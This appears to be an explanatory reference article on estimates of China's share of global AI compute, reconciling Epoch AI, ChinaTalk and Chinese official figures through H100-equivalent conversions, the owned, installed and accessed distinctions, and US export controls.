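# Forecasts of China's Share of Global AI Compute and the Scale of Chinese Training Runs

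## What does a forecast of Chinese AI compute measure?

China's share of global AI compute is the portion of the world's AI computing power that Chinese companies own, house or can use. Policymakers have taken a particular interest in forecasts of it since October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Some analysts forecast a national total or a percentage of the world's stock. Others forecast how large China's biggest data centres will become, or how much computation a Chinese developer will use to train a single model. Analysts with the same evidence can publish very different figures, often because they disagree about which chips count as China's.

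AI compute is the processing capacity of specialised AI chips. A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip performs many of them at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market that the US company Nvidia leads. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and the Chinese company Huawei sells the Ascend series.

Developers use these chips to train models, run them for users, and conduct research experiments. In training, software feeds text or other data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This can take thousands of chips and last for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, continues for as long as people use it and requires more chips as the number of users grows.

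Compute serves as a proxy for AI capacity partly because outsiders can estimate it. Chip companies report revenue, and large data centres are hard to hide, whereas a developer's training data and methods are usually secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI, treats the quantity of chips as a key factor in the ability to do research and to train and deploy models. But a developer with more efficient algorithms gets a better model from the same chips, so a gap in compute may not produce an equal gap in what models can do.

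### Totals, clusters and training runs

A country's total compute is the combined computing power of all its AI chips. A cluster is a group of chips at one site, linked so that they can work on one job. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Total compute limits how many developers, experiments and users a country can support at once, while the largest cluster limits how quickly one developer can train one model at one site. The size of a run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how well they perform and how long they run.

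These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a country has 400,000 identical AI chips. Its largest cluster holds 100,000, and its largest training run uses half of that cluster for 60 days, or 3 million chip-days. A year later the country has 800,000 chips, but its largest cluster now holds only 80,000 because the owner moved some chips to serve customers in other cities. A developer trains on all 80,000 for 120 days, or 9.6 million chip-days. The country's total has doubled and its largest training run has more than tripled, while its largest cluster has shrunk by a fifth. If the world's stock grew from 4 million chips to 16 million over the same year, the country's share fell from 10% to 5%. Whether a forecast that the country would "fall behind" was right depends on which of these quantities is used to judge it.

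Analysts also disagree about which quantity matters. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that China needs only to concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the leading US ones, and that it can do so even if its national total is far behind. CSIS acknowledges that the national total becomes the constraint if a single leading model takes millions of chips by 2030.

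That seems right for training, but a laboratory that matches the largest US training run may still lack the chips to offer the model to hundreds of millions of people, or to run as many experiments before its next training run. Cluster size is also an imperfect guide to run size, because developers can spread one run over several data centres. CSIS cites reports that Chinese developers already do this.

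### Owned, installed and accessed compute

Every national total also depends on a rule for assigning chips to countries. Three are in use:

- Owned compute is the chips that belong to a country's companies, wherever they stand.
- Installed compute is the chips physically inside a country, whoever owns them.
- Accessed compute is all the chips that a country's companies can use, including those they rent abroad.

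If a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre from the US cloud company that owns them, all those chips count towards China's accessed compute but not its owned or installed compute. This arrangement is common. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published a chip count called *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that names a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, as the biggest variable in its estimate of offshore access. The cluster involves ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the US company Oracle.

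Epoch AI publishes an owned figure. Its "China" category covers chips that it infers were sold to companies based in mainland China. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI assigns them to the cloud company, so the figure excludes offshore rental by Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately, and the database includes them only if the reader selects that option, even though a smuggled chip in a Shenzhen data centre is physically in China and under Chinese control. The database does not record where chips are located, though Epoch AI thinks that most Chinese-owned chips are probably in China. If so, owned and installed compute are fairly close, and accessed compute differs widely from both.

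ChinaTalk estimates accessed compute. It estimates the chips inside China by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production, then adds the chips that Chinese companies can access remotely. The remote figure is the least certain, because cloud companies do not disclose how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

In a database like Epoch AI's, each chip has one main owner, so countries' shares of owned compute can add up to 100%. Shares of accessed compute can add up to more than 100% if analysts count a rented chip for both the owner's country and the renter's, such as a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents from an American one. The distinction between owning and using chips also matters within the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, so a ranking of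 chip owners would greatly understate how much compute they have.

Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when the vendor records the revenue, though the chip may not be running in a data centre until weeks or months later. It does not subtract retired chips. To compare a forecast of the chips China will acquire during a year with a forecast of its stock at the end of that year, a reader has to add the chips China already had to the first forecast.

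### H100-equivalents and B300-equivalents

A plain count of chips says little, because chips differ so much in speed. By ChinaTalk's conversion, a million of Nvidia's H20s, a slower chip that the company designed for the Chinese market, have about as much arithmetic speed as 150,000 of its H100s. Analysts therefore convert every chip into a common unit. The most usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

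H100e = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists rated speeds of 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100. One 910C therefore equals about 0.76 H100 equivalents (H100e), and 100,000 of them equal about 76,000 H100e. Some newer forecasts use Nvidia's B300 as the unit instead. At 2,500 trillion operations per second, one B300 equals about 2.5 H100e, so the same 100,000 Huawei chips equal roughly 30,000 B300e.

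The ratio depends on the precision at which the chips are compared, because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI normally compares them at 8 bits, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100 a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second at that precision. Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for the 910C. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that the chip's 8-bit speed is double its 16-bit speed, or between 1,500 and 1,600 trillion operations per second, which equals 0.76 to 0.81 H100e. The choice of precision matters more for the newest chips. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) finds that Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, is substantially more powerful at 4 bits than the H100's generation. A 4-bit comparison would make a B300 worth more than 2.5 H100e.

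These differences matter less than rated speed's omission of memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. When a chip generates text, fetching the model's parameters from memory often takes longer than calculating with them, and bandwidth then matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 has unusually high bandwidth for its arithmetic speed, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than an H100 at serving users, although it counts as only 0.15 H100e. The 910C also compares better on bandwidth than on rated speed. Blablová and Rahman list its bandwidth as 3,200 gigabytes per second, close to the H100's 3,300 but far below the B300's 8,000.

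The speed of the links between chips is critical in training, because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results and slow links leave them waiting. Nvidia's connection moves up to 900 gigabytes per second per chip, compared with 64 for the common industry standard PCIe 4.0. Huawei has built a faster connection for its large systems, but this connection reached less than half of Nvidia's bandwidth in Blablová and Rahman's July 2025 comparison. H100e doesn't account for these differences, so Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, counts as a full H100e.

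Software and reliability are harder to quantify. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, had a twelve-year head start on Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers described as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei sent engineers to large customers to help them move their code. Defective chips are especially disruptive in training, because one failure can interrupt a job running on thousands of chips. Smuggled Nvidia chips are also risky because Nvidia will not repair them.

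In tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reported by Blablová and Rahman, the 910C achieved about 60% of an H100's performance. On that basis, 100,000 of these chips would be worth 60,000 H100e rather than 76,000. Even this may overstate the performance of a large Huawei cluster, because a per-chip figure leaves out the losses that appear only when thousands of chips work together.

### The size of a training run

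For a language model, analysts can estimate training compute without knowing anything about the chips:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the number of operations the chip performs with each parameter for each token. As the token passes through the network, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. The software then compares the model's prediction with the actual text and works backwards through the network. This backward pass takes another 4 operations per parameter, because it needs two calculations that are each about the same size as the forward one. One carries the error back to the preceding layer, and the other finds how much to change each parameter.

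Only active parameters count toward training compute. Many recent models, such as DeepSeek-V3, have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, and the parts it skips do no arithmetic for it. For example, training a model with 500 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full 500 billion would overstate the compute tenfold.

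Analysts can also calculate the same run's compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve and the training time. At 40% of their 16-bit rating, 10,000 H100s would need about nine days to train the imagined model. When a developer publishes both sets of figures, outsiders can check one against the other.

The rule is approximate because it ignores arithmetic that involves no parameters, mainly the comparison of tokens with one another, which takes a lot of compute for very long texts. It also covers only the final training run. Earlier experiments, failed attempts and any later stage in which the model learns from text it generates also need chips. A developer can therefore use much more compute in total than it used for its best-known training run.

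### US chip rules since 2022

The choice between owned, installed and accessed compute matters so much for China because of US export rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers. Until November 2026, these rules mainly covered the sale and shipment of chips, and left Chinese companies considerable room to rent the same chips abroad.

- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of computers that contain them. Nvidia's A100 and H100 were among the chips covered, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The limits included a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay below it.
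- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the chip thresholds, and the controls now took in the A800 and H800. The rule also set a presumption of denial for licences where the buyer in another covered country had its headquarters in China.
- April 2025: The Commerce Department began to require a licence for exports of the H20 to China. The new controls also restricted the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's US competitor AMD, as You and colleagues record.
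- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to sales of Nvidia's H200 and of equivalent or weaker chips to users in China, with case-by-case review in place of a presumption of denial. The H200 has the arithmetic speed of an H100 and more memory. Chinese companies' data centres outside China did not benefit.
- November 2026: BIS (2026) extended the controls to remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length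 of the numbers in bits. An H100 has about 15,800 such units, so the threshold is equal to roughly 760 H100s.

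## How much AI compute does China have?

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of the compute they could use comes to about 14% of the world total. In absolute terms, the estimates range from just over 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e). Chinese officials publish a larger share, which they measure differently.

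The two organisations mostly agree about the chips they both count. ChinaTalk's total is higher because it also includes chips from smaller Chinese manufacturers, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled and rented chips make up almost nine-tenths of the difference and are the hardest to count.

### Chips that Chinese companies own

China's share, just over 5%, is smaller than that of any one of the top US hyperscalers, the companies that build the most data centres. Google owns about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

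Chip companies rarely say how many chips they have sold to whom, so Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing revenue by an average chip price. This is easier for China than for most places, because Nvidia sold nearly all of its A800s, H800s and H20s to Chinese customers. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2025, worth $4.3 billion at $12,000 each. At 0.15 H100e each, these chips add only about 54,000 H100e to China's total.

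Because neither the price nor the revenue is known exactly, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values (a Monte Carlo simulation) and reports the median with the 5th and 95th percentiles. For the H20s in that quarter, the 90% range is 298,000 to 440,000 chips. The A100 estimate involves more guesswork because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide before the October 2022 controls, so Epoch AI relies on Nvidia's disclosures about its revenue from China.

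Huawei's chips are harder to count because Epoch AI has no revenue model for them. It estimates round numbers of 150,000 910C chips and 50,000 older 910B chips in every quarter of 2025. It gives a range of 125,000 to 175,000 for the 910C, but warns that such ranges are "relatively unprincipled" and shouldn't be taken too literally. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it has seen no evidence of significant sales elsewhere.

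Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, so China's 5% share excludes chips made by Chinese companies other than Huawei. It also excludes smuggled chips and compute rented offshore.

### ChinaTalk's count of accessed compute

ChinaTalk's median is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Component | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main basis |
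|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' revenue, through Epoch AI |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Epoch AI's Huawei estimates; company reports |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | Simulations |
| Offshore access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation |

ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data for Nvidia and Huawei chips. For example, its figure for H20s bought by Chinese customers, 1,495,352, is exactly the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The two organisations' agreement about these chips therefore doesn't independently confirm the estimates, and an error in Epoch AI's Huawei numbers would appear in both totals.

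The overall range is probably too wide given the ranges of its four components. Its ends match the sums of the components' low ends and high ends, 1.75 million and 4.8 million, so the total would reach them only if all four components were near the bottom of their ranges or all four were near the top. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a rough calculation gives a 90% range of about 2.2 to 4 million. A wider range could still be justified, because some errors could affect several components at once and a simulation's range covers only the possibilities its author thought of.

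In a companion article, Nick Corvino estimated the total from demand, by calculating how many chips Chinese developers would need to train their models and serve their users. He also got about 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors compared notes only after finishing. The match makes it less likely that the total is badly wrong, but the estimates could agree by luck, since ChinaTalk is confident of its figure only to within an order of magnitude. The demand estimate also can't confirm the individual components of the total, because a model needs the same number of chips whether its developer bought, rented or smuggled them.

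### From 5% to 14%

The two shares can be reconciled in four steps, starting from a world stock of 20 million H100e, the Epoch AI figure that ChinaTalk used.

| Chips counted | China's total (H100e) | World stock (H100e) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 20.0 million | 5.8% |
| Plus other Chinese-made chips (204,000) | 1.37 million | 20.2 million | 6.8% |
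| Plus smuggled chips (452,000) | 1.82 million | 20.2 million | 9.0% |
| Plus offshore access (1,026,000) | 2.85 million | 20.2 million | 14.1% |

The first share covers legal purchases and Huawei chips, the same categories that Epoch AI counts, so it should be close to Epoch AI's. It is 5.8%, slightly higher than Epoch AI's "just over 5%". Rounding in the world stock could explain the difference, since the share would be 5.3% if the stock were 22 million H100e instead of 20 million.

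Epoch AI's figures for the world and for China both leave out chips from other Chinese manufacturers, so these chips have to be added to both. The largest of these manufacturers, T-Head, is owned by the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. It has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are slow and amount to only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin and five smaller firms supply the rest. With all these chips included, China's share of owned compute is nearly 7%.

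Smuggled chips add to China's total but not to the world's. Nvidia recorded the revenue when it sold them to their first buyers, so Epoch AI had already counted them as owned outside China. Reassigning them to China puts its share of the world's installed compute at roughly 9%. The figure is approximate because Chinese companies may keep some of the chips they own in other countries.

Offshore chips are also already counted in the world stock, mostly under the cloud companies that own them. Adding them to China's total gives its accessed compute, which is 14% of the world stock. This share uses ChinaTalk's median estimate, and it could be from 9% to 24% across ChinaTalk's full range. ChinaTalk points out that American customers could presumably rent some of these chips too. Its offshore total also includes clusters that Chinese companies have built abroad for their own use, so the line between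 owned and rented compute is unclear.

The world stock is an estimate, and it grows so fast that its date matters. In January 2026, Epoch AI put it at over 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's database was then incomplete for the last quarter of 2025, because its Nvidia figures stopped on 26 October. With a world stock of 15 million H100e, China's legal purchases and Huawei chips would have been 7.7% of the total instead of 5.8%. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 10% a month. Dividing China's chips in one month by the world's chips in another can therefore make the share wrong by a percentage point or more, even if both counts are exact.

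### The quality of the evidence

Analysts have measured legal purchases best, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their revenue. The high end of ChinaTalk's range is only 1.4 times the low end. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the A100. Epoch AI's Nvidia data begin in 2022, so the total may leave out A100s that Chinese companies bought in 2020 and 2021, though each would add only about 0.3 H100e. ChinaTalk also left out orders for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X that were still awaiting approval in April 2026.

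ChinaTalk is more confident in its figure for Chinese-made chips than in those for smuggling or rental, because it can take sales from company reports. This is reasonable for the smaller manufacturers, several of which plan to list their shares and will have to publish more. But Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total, and Epoch AI warns about Huawei's numbers. The counts for several small manufacturers are also out of date, since they stop around mid-2025.

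Even an exact count of Huawei's chips would leave their total computing power uncertain. ChinaTalk converts 650,000 Huawei 910C chips into 499,000 H100e based on their rated speed. If each chip instead performs at 60% of an H100, as DeepSeek measured in its tests, they equal 390,000 H100e. That would reduce China's share of global compute by about half a percentage point.

The figure for smuggled chips comes from two simulations. For 2024, ChinaTalk used an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That estimate has a median of 140,000 chips and a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100e because it assumed that smugglers mainly dealt in H100s and H200s. For 2025, it ran its own Monte Carlo simulation, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e.

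A single news report can change such an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was initially 240,000 H100e. After news broke that US prosecutors had alleged a plot by executives of the server company Supermicro involving $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk raised the lower bound of its smuggling estimate, and the median rose by 30%.

Epoch AI's later estimate is higher. Its *Geopolitics of AI* cites a report by Isabel Juniewicz, dated 29 April 2026, which estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using this median instead of ChinaTalk's would raise China's installed share from 9% to 10% and its accessed share from 14% to 15%. Each median lies well inside the other estimate's range, so the two estimates are compatible. Neither is precise enough to show whether smuggled chips make up a fifth of the compute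 inside China or nearly half.

Offshore access is the largest of the four components of ChinaTalk's estimate and, in the author's view, the most uncertain. ChinaTalk used tender documents and press reports to simulate the size of the clusters that Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Chip counts are confirmed for only a few sites, such as one used by the Chinese company INF Tech. ChinaTalk then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered access, and by definition there is no direct evidence for how large it should be.

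Data on leased buildings suggest that a million H100e is at least possible. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a September report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that large Chinese technology companies will double their overseas data-centre leases between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 gigawatts. That implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone. Two gigawatts could therefore support about 1.4 million H100s, or enough of the more efficient B300s to provide 1.8 million H100e. Some of the space surely holds ordinary servers or stands empty, but the leases exclude the hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds.

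It is less clear whether a chip rented abroad is as useful as one in China. ChinaTalk argues that delays in sending data over long distances probably prevent Chinese companies from using offshore chips for large training runs. A commenter objected that distance is no obstacle to training and that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad probably matter more. The commenter's argument about distance is stronger, because the chips in a cluster exchange results with one another thousands of times an hour during training but have little need to communicate with the developer's staff in China. Distance would matter much more if a developer tried to split one training run between Malaysia and China.

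ChinaTalk's count also came before the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement to remote use in November 2026. If the rule works, China could use less compute offshore, and its accessed share would fall towards its installed share.

### China's share of known clusters

Earlier, in October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) reported that the United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI compute, China 14% and the European Union 4.8%. It used Epoch AI's dataset of individual AI clusters, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes. According to a note under the Federal Reserve's chart, these clusters, known through July 2025, represent only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, so the percentages are shares of the compute Epoch AI had found. China's 14% matches ChinaTalk's figure by coincidence, since ChinaTalk's depends on a million H100e of offshore access.

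A sample of this kind gives the right share only if analysts find the same proportion of clusters in every country. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e and China has 1 million of them, or 5%. Analysts find 350,000 H100e in China, about a third of its total. In the rest of the world they find 2.15 million out of 19 million, or 11%. The sample then covers 12.5% of the world's compute, and China's share of the sample is 14%, almost three times the true figure. Analysts couldn't detect the error from the sample alone, because they don't know how much they have missed in each country.

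The sample could equally understate China's share, because Chinese companies have reason to hide clusters that contain smuggled chips. Estimates from small samples are also unstable. If the analysts in the example found one more American cluster with 500,000 H100e, China's estimated share would drop from 14% to under 12% without any change in the actual amount of compute.

Delays in learning about new clusters probably raised China's share of the sample. Researchers often learn of a cluster months after the company has bought the chips, so a sample from mid-2025 misses many recent purchases, which were overwhelmingly American. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.4 million H100e worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. H20s, the only model Nvidia then made for China, accounted for only 2,600 H100e of that total. These H20s and Huawei's output gave China 3–4% of the compute that the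 five chip companies sold that quarter, a smaller share than it held of the total stock.

A count based on sales avoids most of these problems because it starts from a total and divides it among owners, but it can't show where the chips went after the first sale. It is still usually the better method for estimating national shares, since revenue covers nearly all the chips in the world, while the known clusters hold at most a fifth of them. The cluster dataset remains useful for the size of individual sites, which sales figures don't show.

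### The ratio between the United States and China

Some analysts compare US and Chinese compute directly, which avoids the need for a world total. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack puts the US advantage at about 9 to 1. In a December 2026 report for IFP, Pilz and Khan estimate the US lead at the end of the year at about 11 to 1 in installed compute and 8 to 1 in accessed compute.

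These ratios are fairly consistent with the shares above. If the United States had 75% of the world's compute, a lead of 11 to 1 would leave China with about 7%, and a lead of 8 to 1 with about 9%. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply a wider gap, since the five US hyperscalers alone own about 13 times as much compute as all Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's figures imply a narrower gap of about 6 to 1, even with the generous assumption that the United States can use all the compute that China can't. This ratio may be lower than IFP's 8 to 1 partly because most of ChinaTalk's data end in 2025, while IFP's estimate is for the end of 2026.

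US companies often build data centres in other countries, according to Epoch AI, so the US total in the ratio also depends on whether compute is counted by location or by owner.

China looks much closer to the United States when measured by the size of its data centres. Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Other published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15, which Everlyn and colleagues attribute partly to the number of private companies in the market. ByteDance, the biggest tenant, publishes no annual accounts for US investors, and several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares.

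Data-centre capacity in gigawatts is a poor guide to AI compute because it includes ordinary servers and empty halls. Vacancy rates in China are high, even though AI companies there are short of capacity. At their rated power, the Nvidia and Huawei chips in Epoch AI's figures for China would draw about 1.5 gigawatts. Doubling that to account for the rest of the data centre gives about 3 gigawatts, an eighth of the 24 gigawatts that Everlyn and colleagues found. Smuggled chips and those from smaller manufacturers would add to this, but most of the capacity must be idle or used for something other than AI.

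Chinese data centres also get less compute than US ones from the same electricity. The H20s used in China draw up to 400 watts each and the B300s used in the US up to 1,400, but the B300 has almost five times the rated speed per watt.

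## Why do Chinese official figures show a larger share?

*China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in September 2026 that China holds an estimated 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46%. The 21% is well above Epoch AI's 5% for owned compute and ChinaTalk's 14% for accessed compute, but it apparently covers all kinds of computing, including ordinary servers.

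Chinese agencies also publish a total for AI compute alone. That total equaled about 8% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, slightly less than an outside count of the chips inside China.

### The official totals

Chinese officials call AI compute "intelligent computing power" and measure it in exaflops (10^18 operations per second). The figures come mainly from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Data Administration (NDA).

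- June 2025: 788 exaflops. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, labels this figure as 16-bit.
- December 2025: 1,590 exaflops, from an NDA report that Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) summarises. The label is again 16-bit, according to 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, a Chinese news article on the same report.
- March 2026: 1,882 exaflops, which an MIIT vice-minister announced in April, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).
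- June 2026: 2,185 exaflops from MIIT, as China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) records. The head of the National Institute of Data Development put the total for the same date at 2,400, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).
- September 2026: 2,592 exaflops, up 146% in a year, from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). This growth rate implies about 1,054 exaflops in September 2025.

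The announcements do not specify which chips count or whether the total includes machines that are switched off. The 1,882 figure was also published without a numerical precision. The two June 2026 figures differ by 10%, so the organisations evidently count slightly differently. If the NDA's end-2025 total was also 10% higher than MIIT's would have been, MIIT's total would have been about 1,450 exaflops.

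### Converting exaflops to H100-equivalents

An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, and an H100's 16-bit speed is 0.989 petaflops. The end-2025 total therefore converts as follows:

1,590,000 petaflops ÷ 0.989 petaflops per H100 ≈ 1.61 million H100e

ChinaTalk counts 1.82 million H100e of chips inside China. The official total is 12% lower, a difference well within the error of ChinaTalk's count. China has 8% of the world's stock by the official total and 9% by ChinaTalk's.

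The result depends heavily on the precision.

| Precision of the 1,590 exaflops | Speed of one H100 (petaflops) | China's total (H100e) | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.979 | 0.80 million | 4% |
| 16-bit | 0.989 | 1.61 million | 8% |
| 32-bit | 0.067 | 24 million | Over 100% |

The NDA's figure cannot be for 32-bit compute, because China would then have more AI compute than the whole world. Reading it as 8-bit is arithmetically possible but contradicts the figure's label.

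Even a total labelled 16-bit could be too high if some operators reported their chips' speed at a lower precision. Huawei's Ascend 950 system, which links 1,024 chips, delivers 1 exaflop at 8 bits and 2 exaflops at 4 bits, according to *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026). At 8 bits, it equals about 500 H100e. If its owner reported the 4-bit figure and an agency added it to a 16-bit total, the system would count as 2,000 H100e. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders couldn't detect it from a national total.

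The close match with ChinaTalk's count may also be partly luck, because the official total grew faster in late 2025 than the known supply of chips. From June to December it rose by 802 exaflops, or about 810,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced only about 264,000 H100e in those six months, and Nvidia sold China very few H20s. The sum is still only 780,000 H100e after adding ChinaTalk's figure for chips smuggled in all of 2025 and every chip the smaller Chinese manufacturers had ever sold.

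The agencies probably found many chips that were already in China. Subtracting those same generous additions from ChinaTalk's year-end count leaves just over a million H100e in June 2025, when the official total was equivalent to only 800,000. Monitoring was still incomplete in July 2026, when the computer scientist Gao Wen said that a live national database covered 70% of the country's computing resources, according to Webull (2026). Alternatively, Huawei or the smugglers may have supplied more chips than outsiders think. If better monitoring is the explanation, the official growth rate of 177% in the year to June 2026 overstates how fast China acquired chips.

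### Where the 21% could come from

Wu's share can't refer to AI chips alone if Epoch AI's world figures are roughly right. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's stock would have reached about 49 million H100e by the end of September 2026. A 21% share would be 10 million H100e, four times the official Chinese total for that month.

Li's account of Wu's remarks includes no method, but an older official study shows how such shares can arise. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, estimated shares of world computing power for 2021 in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)*.

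| Type of computing | World total (exaflops, 32-bit) | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose servers | 369 | 26% | 37% |
| AI servers | 232 | 45% | 28% |
| Supercomputers | 14 | 18% | 48% |
| All | 615 | 33% | 34% |

CAICT multiplied the number of servers shipped each year by the average speed of a server that year, then added up six years of shipments. A server therefore counted for six years whether or not anyone was using it. CAICT also converted AI servers to 32-bit speed. AI chips are much slower at 32 bits than at 16, so this gave more weight to ordinary servers, which made up 60% of the world total.

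Including ordinary servers would raise China's overall share today, but probably not to Wu's 21%. If China still has 26% of the world's general-purpose computing and 8% of its AI compute, ordinary servers would have to supply about 70% of all computing worldwide for China's overall share to reach 21%. That seems unlikely because AI chips have multiplied since 2021.

The rest of the difference may come from how CAICT estimated AI compute. Its method put China far ahead of the United States in AI servers in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with later counts of chips. CAICT may have applied the same average speed to AI servers in every country, which would give too large a share to a country with many slow ones. Speeds vary widely, since one AI server may contain eight of Nvidia's best chips and another a few slow ones.

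Even within China, estimates differ depending on what they include. CAICT gives 202 exaflops for all Chinese servers in 2021 but 140 for computing infrastructure such as data centres. Neither MIIT nor the NDA has said in its recent announcements whether it still uses any part of this method.

### Capacity built and capacity in use

A national total covers many sites that are too small to train a leading model. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告 (2025 年)* (2025), a study of AI computing centres, concludes that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end chips. A centre with a few hundred petaflops, or a few hundred H100e, can run models or train small ones. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of September 2026, according to Xinhua.

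Some of the capacity is also idle. CAICT found that use varies widely between centres, and singled out those built by local governments and state-owned investors. The central government has encouraged construction ahead of demand, and Tao counts more than 30 cities developing AI computing centres. Government-built centres often have to use Chinese hardware. In South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2024), a former manager at the AI company SenseTime said this hardware is compatible only with certain models.

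At the same time, large companies are short of chips. 中国证券报 (2026), a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that Tencent increased its capital spending by only 3% in 2025, less than planned, because it couldn't buy enough GPUs. The two findings are compatible because a company that needs thousands of linked Nvidia chips can't replace them with a few hundred Huawei chips in each of several distant cities.

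The fraction of the total in use is much harder to determine. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) gives a national rack utilisation rate of 71.4% for June 2026, but this covers all computing facilities, and a full rack may hold idle chips. According to Global Times, an NDA platform monitors 1,129 facilities and can assign work to 110 exaflops. That is only 7% of the end-2025 total, though the rest surely includes chips that private companies use themselves.

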